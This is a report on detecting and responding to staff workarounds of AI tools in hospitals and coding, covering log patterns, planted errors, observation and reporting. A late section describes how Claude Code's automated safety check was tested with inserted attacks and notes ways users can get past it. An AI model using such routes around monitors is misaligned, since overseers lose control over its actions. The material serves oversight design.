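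SWORD's developers tested it on a week of data from a university hospital in Utrecht, covering 341 emergency department patients and 31 ward patients with strokes or related conditions. The data were good enough for nine of the 13 patterns. One physician from each department reviewed the results in an interview of about 90 minutes, whereas earlier studies based on observation and interviews had taken 20 to 30 hours of experts' time. The physicians confirmed 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024) describes all 11 as previously undiscovered.

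Some of these workarounds would have been hard to guess. At weekends, the emergency department was the only place where staff could easily register new patients, so they registered some patients there who were going straight to a ward. The log therefore contained emergency visits that never took place. When the department was busy, staff sent patients home before completing the checks the software required. They moved these patients to a part of the screen meant for people elsewhere in the hospital, labelled them "Administrative", and completed the checks later.

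### False leads and blind spots

Many of the cases that SWORD flags are not workarounds. *Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the patterns at two German companies. At a manufacturer of safety equipment, seven patterns led to real workarounds and eight to false leads. At an energy company, one led to a real workaround and five to false leads. In total, 13 of the 21 patterns that produced a result led to false leads, which included rare but legitimate orders and a data change made for an audit. These figures count patterns, so the share of individual cases that were false could be higher or lower.

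Software can reduce false leads by learning from the expert's verdicts. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) describes a model that combined the patterns and reached an F1 score of about 0.75 after an expert had judged only 10 to 15 cases. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are workarounds with the share of workarounds that the software flags. If the two shares were equal, the software would find about three quarters of the workarounds, and about a quarter of its leads would be false.

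The choice of expert matters too. The two physicians in Utrecht found it harder to judge cases that involved only nurses. With an AI scribe, a senior physician who skims her own drafts might see nothing wrong with a list of very fast signatures. A deployer could reduce this risk by showing the list to people in at least two jobs.

Even a well-chosen expert cannot find workarounds that leave no trace in the data. Nurses in Utrecht sometimes phoned the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription had arrived, and neither the call nor the answer was recorded. A physician's use of a chatbot on their own phone also goes unrecorded. Martin, Gielen and Bergs (2024), in *Process Mining Using Electronic Health Records Data*, observed how nurses at a Belgian hospital worked and how they recorded that work, and concluded that the records would give a "highly fragmented and inaccurate view" of the nurses'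 work.

### Warning signs in an AI tool's log

Deployers could adapt several SWORD patterns to AI tools. The SWORD studies dealt with hospital care, purchasing and manufacturing, so the signals in this table are predictions by analogy.

| Signal | Type of pattern | Possible workaround | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time from opening a draft to signing it | Time | Signing unread | She read it earlier on another screen |
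| Fewer edits per draft | Sequence | Reviewers have stopped looking for errors | The drafts have improved |
| Approvals in bursts | Time | Approving in batches | She read the notes during the day and signed them together |
| New standing permissions | Sequence | A programmer is tired of requests and approves a whole class of commands | The agent works only on disposable files |
| More overrides with a vague reason | Data | Staff pick any reason to clear the screen | The menu has no suitable reason |
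| Falling use | Sequence | Staff bypass the tool or use an unapproved one | The mix of patients or tasks has changed |

Time to signature is the easiest signal to interpret. A 600-word draft note takes about 144 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A physician who signs it 15 seconds after first opening it can't have read it in full, because she would have had to read 2,400 words a minute. The deployer should add up all the time the draft was on her screen, because she may have opened it twice. A long interval doesn't show that she read the note, since she could have been on the phone.

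Applying SWORD's ranking directly to these times would probably pick out the wrong cases. A duration can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and the lists in Utrecht consisted mostly of unusually high values. Suppose physicians keep drafts open for an average of 120 seconds, with a standard deviation of 150. A signature after five seconds is then less than one standard deviation below the average, while a draft left open for an hour over lunch is 23 above it and would top the list. Ranking notes by the implied reading speed instead would put the fastest signatures first.

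Even then, nobody stands out if nearly everyone signs within 15 seconds. Löhr and colleagues point out that no method that looks for variation within a given period will detect a dominant workaround. They suggest also looking for drift in overall performance figures. A clinic could plot the median reading speed for each week since launch and compare it with a fixed limit that allows for fast readers, such as 500 words a minute.

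Some signals are easier to interpret together. Falling use of the approved scribe could mean that clinicians are typing again, but if pasted text increases at the same time, some may have switched to an unapproved tool. A deployer can also reorder the menu of override reasons to test whether staff choose them sincerely. If the first reason loses much of its share when moved to the bottom, staff were probably choosing it for its position.

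### When staff know what is being measured

If a clinic tells physicians to spend at least two minutes on each note, they can open a draft, make a phone call and then sign it, which increases the recorded review time without improving the review. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Edits are just as easy to fake, since a physician can change a comma. Review times and edits are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for workarounds than as targets.

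Measuring work can also change how people do it. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses from the American health company's advice lines said that nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or performance meetings. One nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of lowering her own monthly score. Another, who is also a union representative, said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for going against the software's recommendations. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess performance and says that people oversee its monitoring tools.

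The nurses gave their accounts during a dispute, when their union was about to negotiate a contract, and nobody has measured the effect on patients. But if nurses do lose points for disagreeing with software, the log will record more agreement, which a manager could mistake for evidence that the software is good.

A limit on call length pushes staff to hurry, while a minimum reading time would push them to slow down, but a hospital could easily impose both kinds of pressure. A physician with a full schedule could then meet the minimum reading time without falling behind by leaving the next draft open while she examines a patient.

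Nurses already have reason to be wary of more measurement. In a survey reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals said that AI was tracking their behaviour. At an event covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, a nurses' representative said that hospitals don't always tell staff when they introduce AI, even where they have agreed to. The Michigan Health & Hospital Association disagreed that AI is a tool for monitoring workers. But even if a hospital keeps a log for patient safety, it can later use that log as evidence in a performance meeting.

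A deployer can reduce these problems by telling staff which signals it collects, reporting them by team, and keeping them out of individual appraisals. The deployer then loses an easy way to deal with the few people who never read anything, but it will probably learn more about everyone else, because they have less reason to disguise what they do. There may also be a legal reason for restraint in the EU. The AI Act lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a deployer that buys AI to look for careless reviewers might take on more duties than it has for the scribe itself.

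### Planting errors

A test with planted errors is harder to pass without doing the review, because the reviewer has to find the error. The deployer inserts known errors into a small random sample of the tool's drafts before anyone reviews them, then calculates the share of these errors that reviewers correct.

Airport security has used a version of this method for more than two decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then shows her that the image was a test. It also alerts her if she missed one. Companies do something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails.

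Planted errors in clinical notes should resemble the ones the tool makes. They could include a wrong dose, a symptom the patient denied, or a missing allergy. Omissions are especially important to include because AI scribes make so many of them. The deployer should count an error as caught only if the reviewer fixed it, since physicians in the simulated exercise with patient messages often edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

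The airport method is safer than its clinical counterpart because the bag never contains a weapon, whereas a wrong dose in a note could reach a patient. The following safeguards are a proposal, and a hospital would also need approval from whoever oversees its patient safety and research ethics.

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A clinician signs the note with the error in it | The software shows her the error and restores the correct text before it files anything |
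| She leaves the note unfinished | The software restores the correct text when she closes it, or after a few minutes |
| A colleague, a patient or another AI tool reads the false text | The error appears only on the reviewer's screen, and the stored draft stays correct |
| She orders a drug on the basis of the false text | The software reveals the test as soon as she starts an order |
| The software fails to remove an error | A named person keeps a separate list and checks every planted error the same day |

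Anthropic's planted-command experiment also changed only the displayed text. A hospital should first try the whole procedure on invented patients. If the hospital can't make the safeguards reliable, it can keep using invented patients, though clinicians may realise these patients are invented because they have never met them.

It seems fair and necessary to tell staff in advance that the drafts will contain occasional planted errors, because a clinician who discovers one by accident may stop trusting the record. Clinicians who know about the planted errors may also read more carefully, which benefits patients but makes the catch rate higher than it would be without the test.

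### How many errors to plant

A few planted errors can't show whether review is getting worse, because the catch rate varies by chance. The number needed in each period, n, depends on the two catch rates the deployer wants to tell apart, p₁ and p₂, and on their average, p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04. The result is 81.2, so the deployer needs 82 planted errors in each period.

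| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors needed per period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 294 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 80% to 40% | 23 |

A department with 40 clinicians who each sign 20 notes a day produces 16,000 signed notes in 20 working days, so 82 planted errors would affect about one note in 195, or roughly two notes per clinician. Even at two minutes each, checking them would take the whole department less than three hours a month. A practice with five clinicians would have to plant an error in one note in 24. This would be a nuisance and would distort the result, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. A small practice might do better to plant fewer errors and accept that it will detect only a large fall.

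The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If some clinicians catch nearly everything and others almost nothing, results from the same person are related, and the department will need somewhat more than 82. With only two planted errors, a clinician can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to show how good she is. Managers would therefore have no statistical basis for using the results in appraisals.

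Combining the catch rate with the log can help show why reviewers missed an error. A physician who misses a wrong dose after eight seconds has probably skipped the review. One who misses it after three minutes has more likely reviewed the draft but made a mistake, and telling her to follow the procedure won't help. Similarly, a fall in edits per draft probably means that the drafts have improved if the catch rate holds steady, or that review has got worse if the catch rate falls too.

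Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors too. If the deployer always changes a dose, clinicians may check the doses and skip the rest. Colleagues can also warn each other when a new round begins. Varying the type and timing of the errors makes this harder. A programmer who has given a coding agent broad standing permission never sees the request to approve a planted command. The deployer should count these cases separately, since they show how much work has no approval step.

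### Watching and asking

An observer can see things that no log contains, such as barcodes stuck to a doorjamb or a physician dictating into her own phone. An observer can also follow the whole job, whereas each log covers one system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a single night shift, including summaries and orders that she has to check for errors. A hospital that studied only one tool's log might see hurried reviews without learning that she was dividing her attention among all these systems.

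People behave differently when someone watches them. The Norwegian nurse, for example, used her scanner only while the researchers were there. A deployer with a good log can estimate this effect. Suppose a physician's median time per draft is 90 seconds during an observer's visits and 35 seconds on other days. She was then working more carefully during the visits, and the difference suggests how much the observer's presence changed her work. Busy shifts may explain part of the difference, so the comparison should use days with similar numbers of patients. Longer visits may also help, because keeping up an unusual routine for a week is tiring.

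Reading is harder to observe than scanning, since a physician may look at the screen without noticing the dose. The observer can ask her to think aloud as she reviews a draft, although this probably makes her more thorough. The observer can also wait until she has signed the note, then immediately ask her what it says about one drug. The observer should ask only occasionally, or the physician will start to prepare for the question.

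Interviews can show why staff use a workaround. Late entries in the log of vital signs could have looked like forgetfulness, and only the nurses' explanations revealed the shortage of portable computers. *From automatic workaround detection to process improvement* treats workarounds as symptoms of an underlying barrier and argues that an organisation has to understand that barrier before it can choose a suitable improvement.

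Asking staff "Do you review every note?" invites a yes. A question such as "What did you do the last time you were running late and had six drafts waiting?" is easier to answer honestly because it assumes that people adapt. Group interviews may also help, since one of the Australian nurses was more open about workarounds in a group than alone.

Observing staff takes too much time to cover everyone, and a few dozen hours won't reliably show how often a rare workaround happens. Early in a deployment, observation is mainly useful for learning what to look for. Beerepoot and colleagues propose that organisations keep a collection of workarounds found by watching and asking staff, and start their log searches from it.

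### Making it safe to report

Staff could tell a deployer about a workaround long before an analyst found it, but many have good reasons not to. Several of the Kaiser nurses spoke to The Markup only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Nurses at the hospitals Tucker and Edmondson studied seldom reported even missing supplies, for which nobody would have blamed them.

American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information and cannot punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for breaking a rule, but only if the violation was unintentional. A hospital that copied this scheme unchanged would protect a physician who read a draft and missed an error, but not one who admitted that she had stopped reading. A scheme for reporting workarounds also needs to protect staff who report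 deliberate departures from procedure, with clear exceptions for fraud and for concealing harm to a patient.

A safety officer or a staff representative outside the department would be a better recipient for reports than a physician's manager, because she may hesitate to tell the person who sets her schedule that it leaves no time for review. Reporting should take no more than a minute, perhaps using a button in the tool that attaches the draft automatically. Someone should also tell whoever made the report what happened next, because people have little reason to report again if nothing seems to change.

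According to The Markup, a coalition of Kaiser unions runs a "see something, say something" campaign that asks staff to tell the unions about AI tools they see at work, because the coalition believes managers often introduce such tools without notice. If staff tell their union about a tool but not their employer, the employer's reporting channel probably isn't working.

The number of reports staff make is a poor measure of how many workarounds they use. It can rise because the tool has got worse or because staff have started to trust the reporting channel, and it can fall because they have given up on the tool or the channel. Reports also provide little information about silent failures. They are most useful for finding obstacles, such as an AI scribe that loses its connection in certain rooms.

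### A proposal for the first 90 days

The following plan combines the four methods for a department of about 40 clinicians with a new AI scribe. It is based on the evidence above, but no one has tested it as a whole.

| When | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Agree with staff and their representatives what to measure, who sees it and what it may not be used for | Promises are less convincing once people have seen the first results |
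| Before launch | Check that the log stores the original draft, each opening and each signature, and try planted errors on invented patients | The deployer can't recreate missing data later |
| Days 1 to 10 | Open the reporting channel, and observe several clinicians, including on an evening or a busy shift | Staff are still discovering the obstacles |
| Days 11 to 40 | Plant the first 82 errors and record the warning signals, without setting targets | This gives a baseline before habits settle |
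| Days 41 to 60 | Rank the most unusual cases, and show them to a physician and to someone in another job | There are now enough notes to see what is unusual |
| Days 61 to 90 | Plant another 82 errors, compare the two catch rates, and observe again where the methods disagree | Many clinicians have now seen several hundred drafts |

If the department can start its teams on different dates, it will also be easier to tell later whether a habit spread by imitation or had a shared cause.

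A team of programmers could follow much the same order, but record standing permissions instead of signing times and plant commands instead of wrong doses. A small practice without an analyst could skip the ranking and use the reading-speed limit, a few planted errors and regular conversations with staff.

The methods may be most useful when their results conflict. Suppose the median time per draft rises from 40 seconds to 130 in the month after managers mention it at a meeting, while the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Clinicians are probably keeping drafts open without reading them, and the deployer should stop treating the time as evidence of review. If instead the time falls and the catch rate holds, clinicians may have found a faster way to check the parts of the note that matter, and an observer could ask them to demonstrate it.

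## When should a workaround be stopped, and when should the tool be changed?

Some people want managers to enforce the procedure when staff work around a tool, because they see workarounds as violations that erode a safeguard. Others see them as skilled repairs of badly designed tools, and want managers to find the faults staff are working around and fix them properly.

### Violation or repair?

The argument for enforcing a safeguard is that it works when staff use it, and that people who skip it are badly placed to judge when that is safe. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* gives some of the best evidence. After a Dutch hospital introduced scanning and automated packaging, 13.0% of scanned drugs involved an error, compared with 19.5% of unscanned ones. All the potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs.

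These figures probably overstate the scan's effect. A nurse can't scan a drug she forgets to give, so omissions would mostly count as unscanned. The published rates also imply that nurses scanned about 57% of drugs. Potentially harmful errors then occurred with about 0.7% of unscanned drugs, compared with 3.0% of all drugs before the change. Something other than the scan, perhaps the packaging or chance, must have lowered the error rate for unscanned drugs too. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021) conclude that scanning probably reduces errors, but that much of the evidence comes from weak before-and-after studies without controls.

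Those who see workarounds as repair can point to cases where staff knew something the system did not take into account. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) describes one at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

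A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case, but said that the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The story is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done to the patient. The alert may even have been correct, since a patient with failing kidneys can have sepsis. Changing the protocol that turned the alert into an order might therefore help the hospital more than changing the AI.

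Hart also objected openly, so the physician could weigh his reasons. If he had instead hung the bag, run it as slowly as possible and charted the fluids as ordered, the patient might have been just as safe. But the record would have been false, and nobody would have learned that the protocol needed an exception for kidney failure.

Staff can only disagree openly if the tool and their managers allow it. Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, reports that 29% of 2,300 nurses surveyed by National Nurses United said they could not override an AI system's classifications when they disagreed. The nurses belonged to the union, which campaigns against many uses of AI in hospitals, so the figure may not hold for nurses in general. Wells and Park's fictional nurse, a composite character, spends a week looking for someone who can override an AI scheduling system. Her story can't show how common the problem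 is, and its publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Even so, the difficulty of overriding a tool, which both sources describe, could plausibly lead to workarounds. A nurse who can't correct a score that makes her patient look less ill than he is might chart extra symptoms to raise it.

At Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, nurses pressed for a written commitment before the hospital introduced software that estimates how much care patients need. According to Hwang, management stated in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. One nurse said it was now up to staff to enforce the memo.

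With many workarounds, an organisation should both stop the practice and fix the problem that caused it. A hospital should stop nurses scanning copied wristbands, but unless it also replaces the wristbands that won't scan, nurses will need another workaround.

### Four possible responses

Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, sort the possible responses to a workaround into four groups. They tried out this grouping on a ward of about 30 beds in a Dutch hospital, where they found 12 workarounds through 22 hours of interviews and observation.

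| Response | What the organisation does | Management effort | Does the official procedure change? | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Forbids the workaround or removes the need for it | High | No | Give senior medical students a login that lets them do their work, so they stop using a physician's |
| Redesign | Reorganises the process that led to it | High | Yes | Replace a discharge checklist full of irrelevant tasks |
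| Adopt | Makes the workaround the official procedure | Lower | Yes | None chosen |
| Ignore | Takes no action | Low | No | Let nurses look up how full other departments are |

For each workaround, the researchers wrote a short summary of who used it, why, and how it affected time, cost, quality and flexibility. One described nurses who gave their personal code to confirm a colleague's drug without checking it. This saved time and left the second nurse free for other work, but made errors easier to miss. The ward's team leader usually chose to prevent a workaround, redesign the process, or both. He cared most about quality and flexibility, and he learned of solutions he hadn't known about from many of the summaries.

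The study is better evidence that the method helps managers think than that it improves care. The researchers couldn't verify whether the hospital carried out the decisions, and one of them worked for a consultancy that had the hospital as a client. The study also gives conflicting accounts of how the team leader responded to nurses writing measurements on paper. In one he chose to prevent it, and in the other he chose to ignore it. *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems* (van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues, 2019) later used the same four responses in retail, so they are not specific to hospitals.

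### Working through an example

Before choosing among the four responses, a deployer could ask whether the check still works and then what obstacle staff are avoiding, though this order isn't fixed. Suppose a clinic requires physicians to review each AI-drafted note straight after the visit, but many sign about 20 notes together at the end of the day because, they say, the next patient is always waiting.

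The clinic can't choose sensibly until it knows what happens during those signing sessions. It could look at how long each draft was open, plant errors, and ask colleagues whether anyone needed the notes earlier. Different findings would lead to different responses:

- **Physicians catch as many errors in the evening as after a visit, and nobody needs the notes sooner.** The clinic should adopt the practice. It could require signing on the same day and, at two minutes a note, set aside 40 minutes for it. Ignoring the practice would cost less, but careful physicians would still be breaking the written rule.
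- **They catch wrong doses but miss omissions, because they have forgotten what patients said.** The clinic should redesign the review. Physicians could check drugs, allergies and new symptoms straight after the visit and leave the rest until evening.
- **They sign all 20 in two minutes and catch almost nothing.** The clinic should prevent this, perhaps by removing a "sign all" button. But if the schedule still has no 40 minutes for review, physicians will probably click 20 times instead, so the clinic also has to change the schedule.

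If the results are unclear, the clinic could let the practice continue for a month while it collects more data, provided that nobody acts on an unsigned draft. Beerepoot and van de Weerd recommend monitoring any decision for an agreed period and then reconsidering it. A change to the AI scribe's model would be another reason to reconsider.

### What happened when hospitals repaired causes or set targets

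Removing an obstacle can help, but hospitals often change several things at once. Relias Media describes a Pennsylvania health system where the scanning software recorded many wrong-patient scans. Nurses had been leaving the previous patient's details in the scanner because clearing them took too many clicks. Some also scanned the drug before the patient. The health system retrained staff and put STOP signs on the mobile computers reminding them of the right order, which helped reduce wrong-patient scans. The signs didn't remove any clicks, though, so nurses could still have the same reason to use the workaround.

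The American burn unit with low scanning rates held staff talks, posted each nurse's rate publicly and introduced smartphones that could scan. According to Thielges and colleagues, 50% of nurses met the 95% target in March 2024, before the changes. The share stayed near 50% for the first two months, rose to about 67% for the next three, and reached 83% in September. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the phones, the publicity or something else caused the increase. Posting rates publicly also gives nurses a reason to scan copied barcodes to raise their rates.

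*Raising the barcode* (Grailey, Brazier and Franklin, 2024) provides stronger evidence on feedback. For 18 weeks, five wards in a London hospital trust received weekly feedback on scanning that was designed with nurses and partly presented as a game. Scanning rose from 15% of doses to 38%. Grailey and colleagues compared these wards with 14 others, which makes it more likely that the feedback caused the rise. Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and scanning then levelled off far below the 95% target. Feedback can persuade nurses who could scan but don't, but it doesn't fix barcodes that won't scan.

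The best-known target comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals. Its *Factsheet* (2026) asks hospitals to use scanning in all their units of certain types, such as intensive care and maternity, and to scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of bedside doses in those units. The software must also give five kinds of warning, and the hospital must have at least six of eight processes against workarounds.

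In its survey workbook, Leapfrog Group (2026) lists eight processes for addressing workarounds. A hospital should have spare equipment, a help desk that responds to urgent problems, and a committee that reviews scanning data. It should also have someone observe staff using the system, and it should involve unit nursing leaders. The hospital should use what it learns in improvement projects, evaluate those projects, and tell staff how it resolved problems that may have led to workarounds. This approach is based on the assumption that workarounds have causes worth finding, so the standard combines enforcement with fixing those causes.

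Medical Economics (2026) reports that 93% of hospitals met Leapfrog's scanning standard in 2025, up from 47% in 2018. Leapfrog has changed the requirements over the years, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. BioSpace's *New Report on Bar Code Medication Administration* describes an earlier Leapfrog report in which nearly four in five hospitals had all the recommended processes against workarounds, but having these processes did not guarantee a high scanning rate. Hospitals that missed the standard usually did so because they scanned too few doses or lacked some of the software's warnings.

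A high scanning rate can also hide scans of substitute barcodes. In ECRI's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, only 53% of respondents said their hospital had fully adopted steps against scanning "proxy" barcodes, such as copies, while 76% said it regularly reviewed compliance data. Respondents said barriers included barcode images that nurses could find online and compliance reports that don't show what is really happening. The 2026 survey had 93 respondents, so it can't establish national rates, but it raises a concern about one detail of Leapfrog's standard. A hospital that reaches 95% in all relevant units can answer "does not apply" to the question about improvement projects, even if copied barcodes helped it get there.

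### Fewer checks, with more at stake

Deployers of AI tools could ask staff to check fewer outputs and spend longer on each. Some evidence suggests that people prefer this. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or focus on borderline cases. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than individual commands, though not always because they found a danger.

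Checking fewer outputs more closely helps only if the selected outputs contain enough of the errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, and reviewers have 400 minutes. If they spend 24 seconds on every note and catch a fifth of the errors, they find two. If they instead spend two minutes on each of 200 selected notes and catch half the errors in them, they find more than two only if those notes contain more than four. A clinic could replace these invented numbers with its own estimates by fully checking a random sample of notes.

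Selective checking could lead staff to avoid the checks. If a clinic reviews only notes that change a drug, a hurried physician might describe a changed dose as "continued". A programmer might split a large change into several small ones that fall below the threshold for review. A note could also be missed by accident if an AI scribe silently leaves out a new drug, because the note would then look routine. The clinic would therefore still need to check a random sample of the notes that seem safe. No study appears to have measured how often staff avoid selective checks in these ways.

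### Oversight as a proper job

A deployer could also treat oversight as work that needs its own time, authority and feedback. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors had to review at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and comment on how the assistant should behave.

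The tutors had enough freedom and generally found the workload manageable, but the task felt repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then added several features, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, but still doubted that their work mattered. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing link between what overseers report and how the system behaves. They didn't measure whether the tutors found more errors, so the study gives stronger evidence that working conditions improved than that oversight did.

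Even these overseers developed workarounds. Before the sharing page existed, they sent one another anonymised conversations through private channels. One tutor used a feature meant for messaging students to comment on specific AI errors, because the official form covered only the conversation as a whole. Both workarounds made up for something the software lacked, and the researchers had already built the sharing page in response to the first.

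A weekly quota could lead to a less helpful workaround. Tutors could filter conversations by length, so a tutor short of time could choose the five shortest. The study doesn't report anyone doing this, but tutors did use the filter to find the conversations that interested them most, which may not be the ones where the AI did the most harm. A hospital with dedicated reviewers would also have to watch for physicians who stop reading notes because someone else is paid to read them.

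Staff can lose time for oversight when an organisation counts only the time AI saves. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent now phones patients before heart procedures. Scientific American reports that the department director said the agent saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, and that a nurse testified that nurses must still check its work. If the time spent on those checks hasn't already been subtracted from the 200 hours, cutting staffing by that amount will leave nurses without time to do them.

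### An automated check instead of routine approval

An organisation can also stop asking people to approve routine actions. Claude Code's automated check examines each action and blocks those it classes as risky. It blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the check by inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic says these attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

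The new check removes one existing workaround by suspending rules that would let the agent run any Python program without review, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. The check is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but a programmer can get around this by leaving the automated mode or running the command herself. If her employer has dropped human approval because it trusts the check, that command might run without anyone else examining it.

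Programmers will probably take these ways out more often if the check blocks more harmless work. At one company, Gusto, the check blocked an action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. To find out, a deployer could review a sample of blocked actions. It could also record how often programmers leave the automated mode soon after a block.

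After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users might take these requests more seriously because they see few of them, or approve them quickly because the blocks have frustrated them. The published experiment tested people who saw requests throughout the session, so it doesn't show which is more likely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

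Automating the review of clinical notes is harder to justify, because AI reviewers have been poor at finding omissions. An automated check could compare the doses in a draft with the prescription record, while the physician looks for anything the patient said that the AI scribe left out. But the physician might assume that a note with no warnings is complete, so the clinic should test whether she notices details deliberately removed from notes before it shortens her review time.
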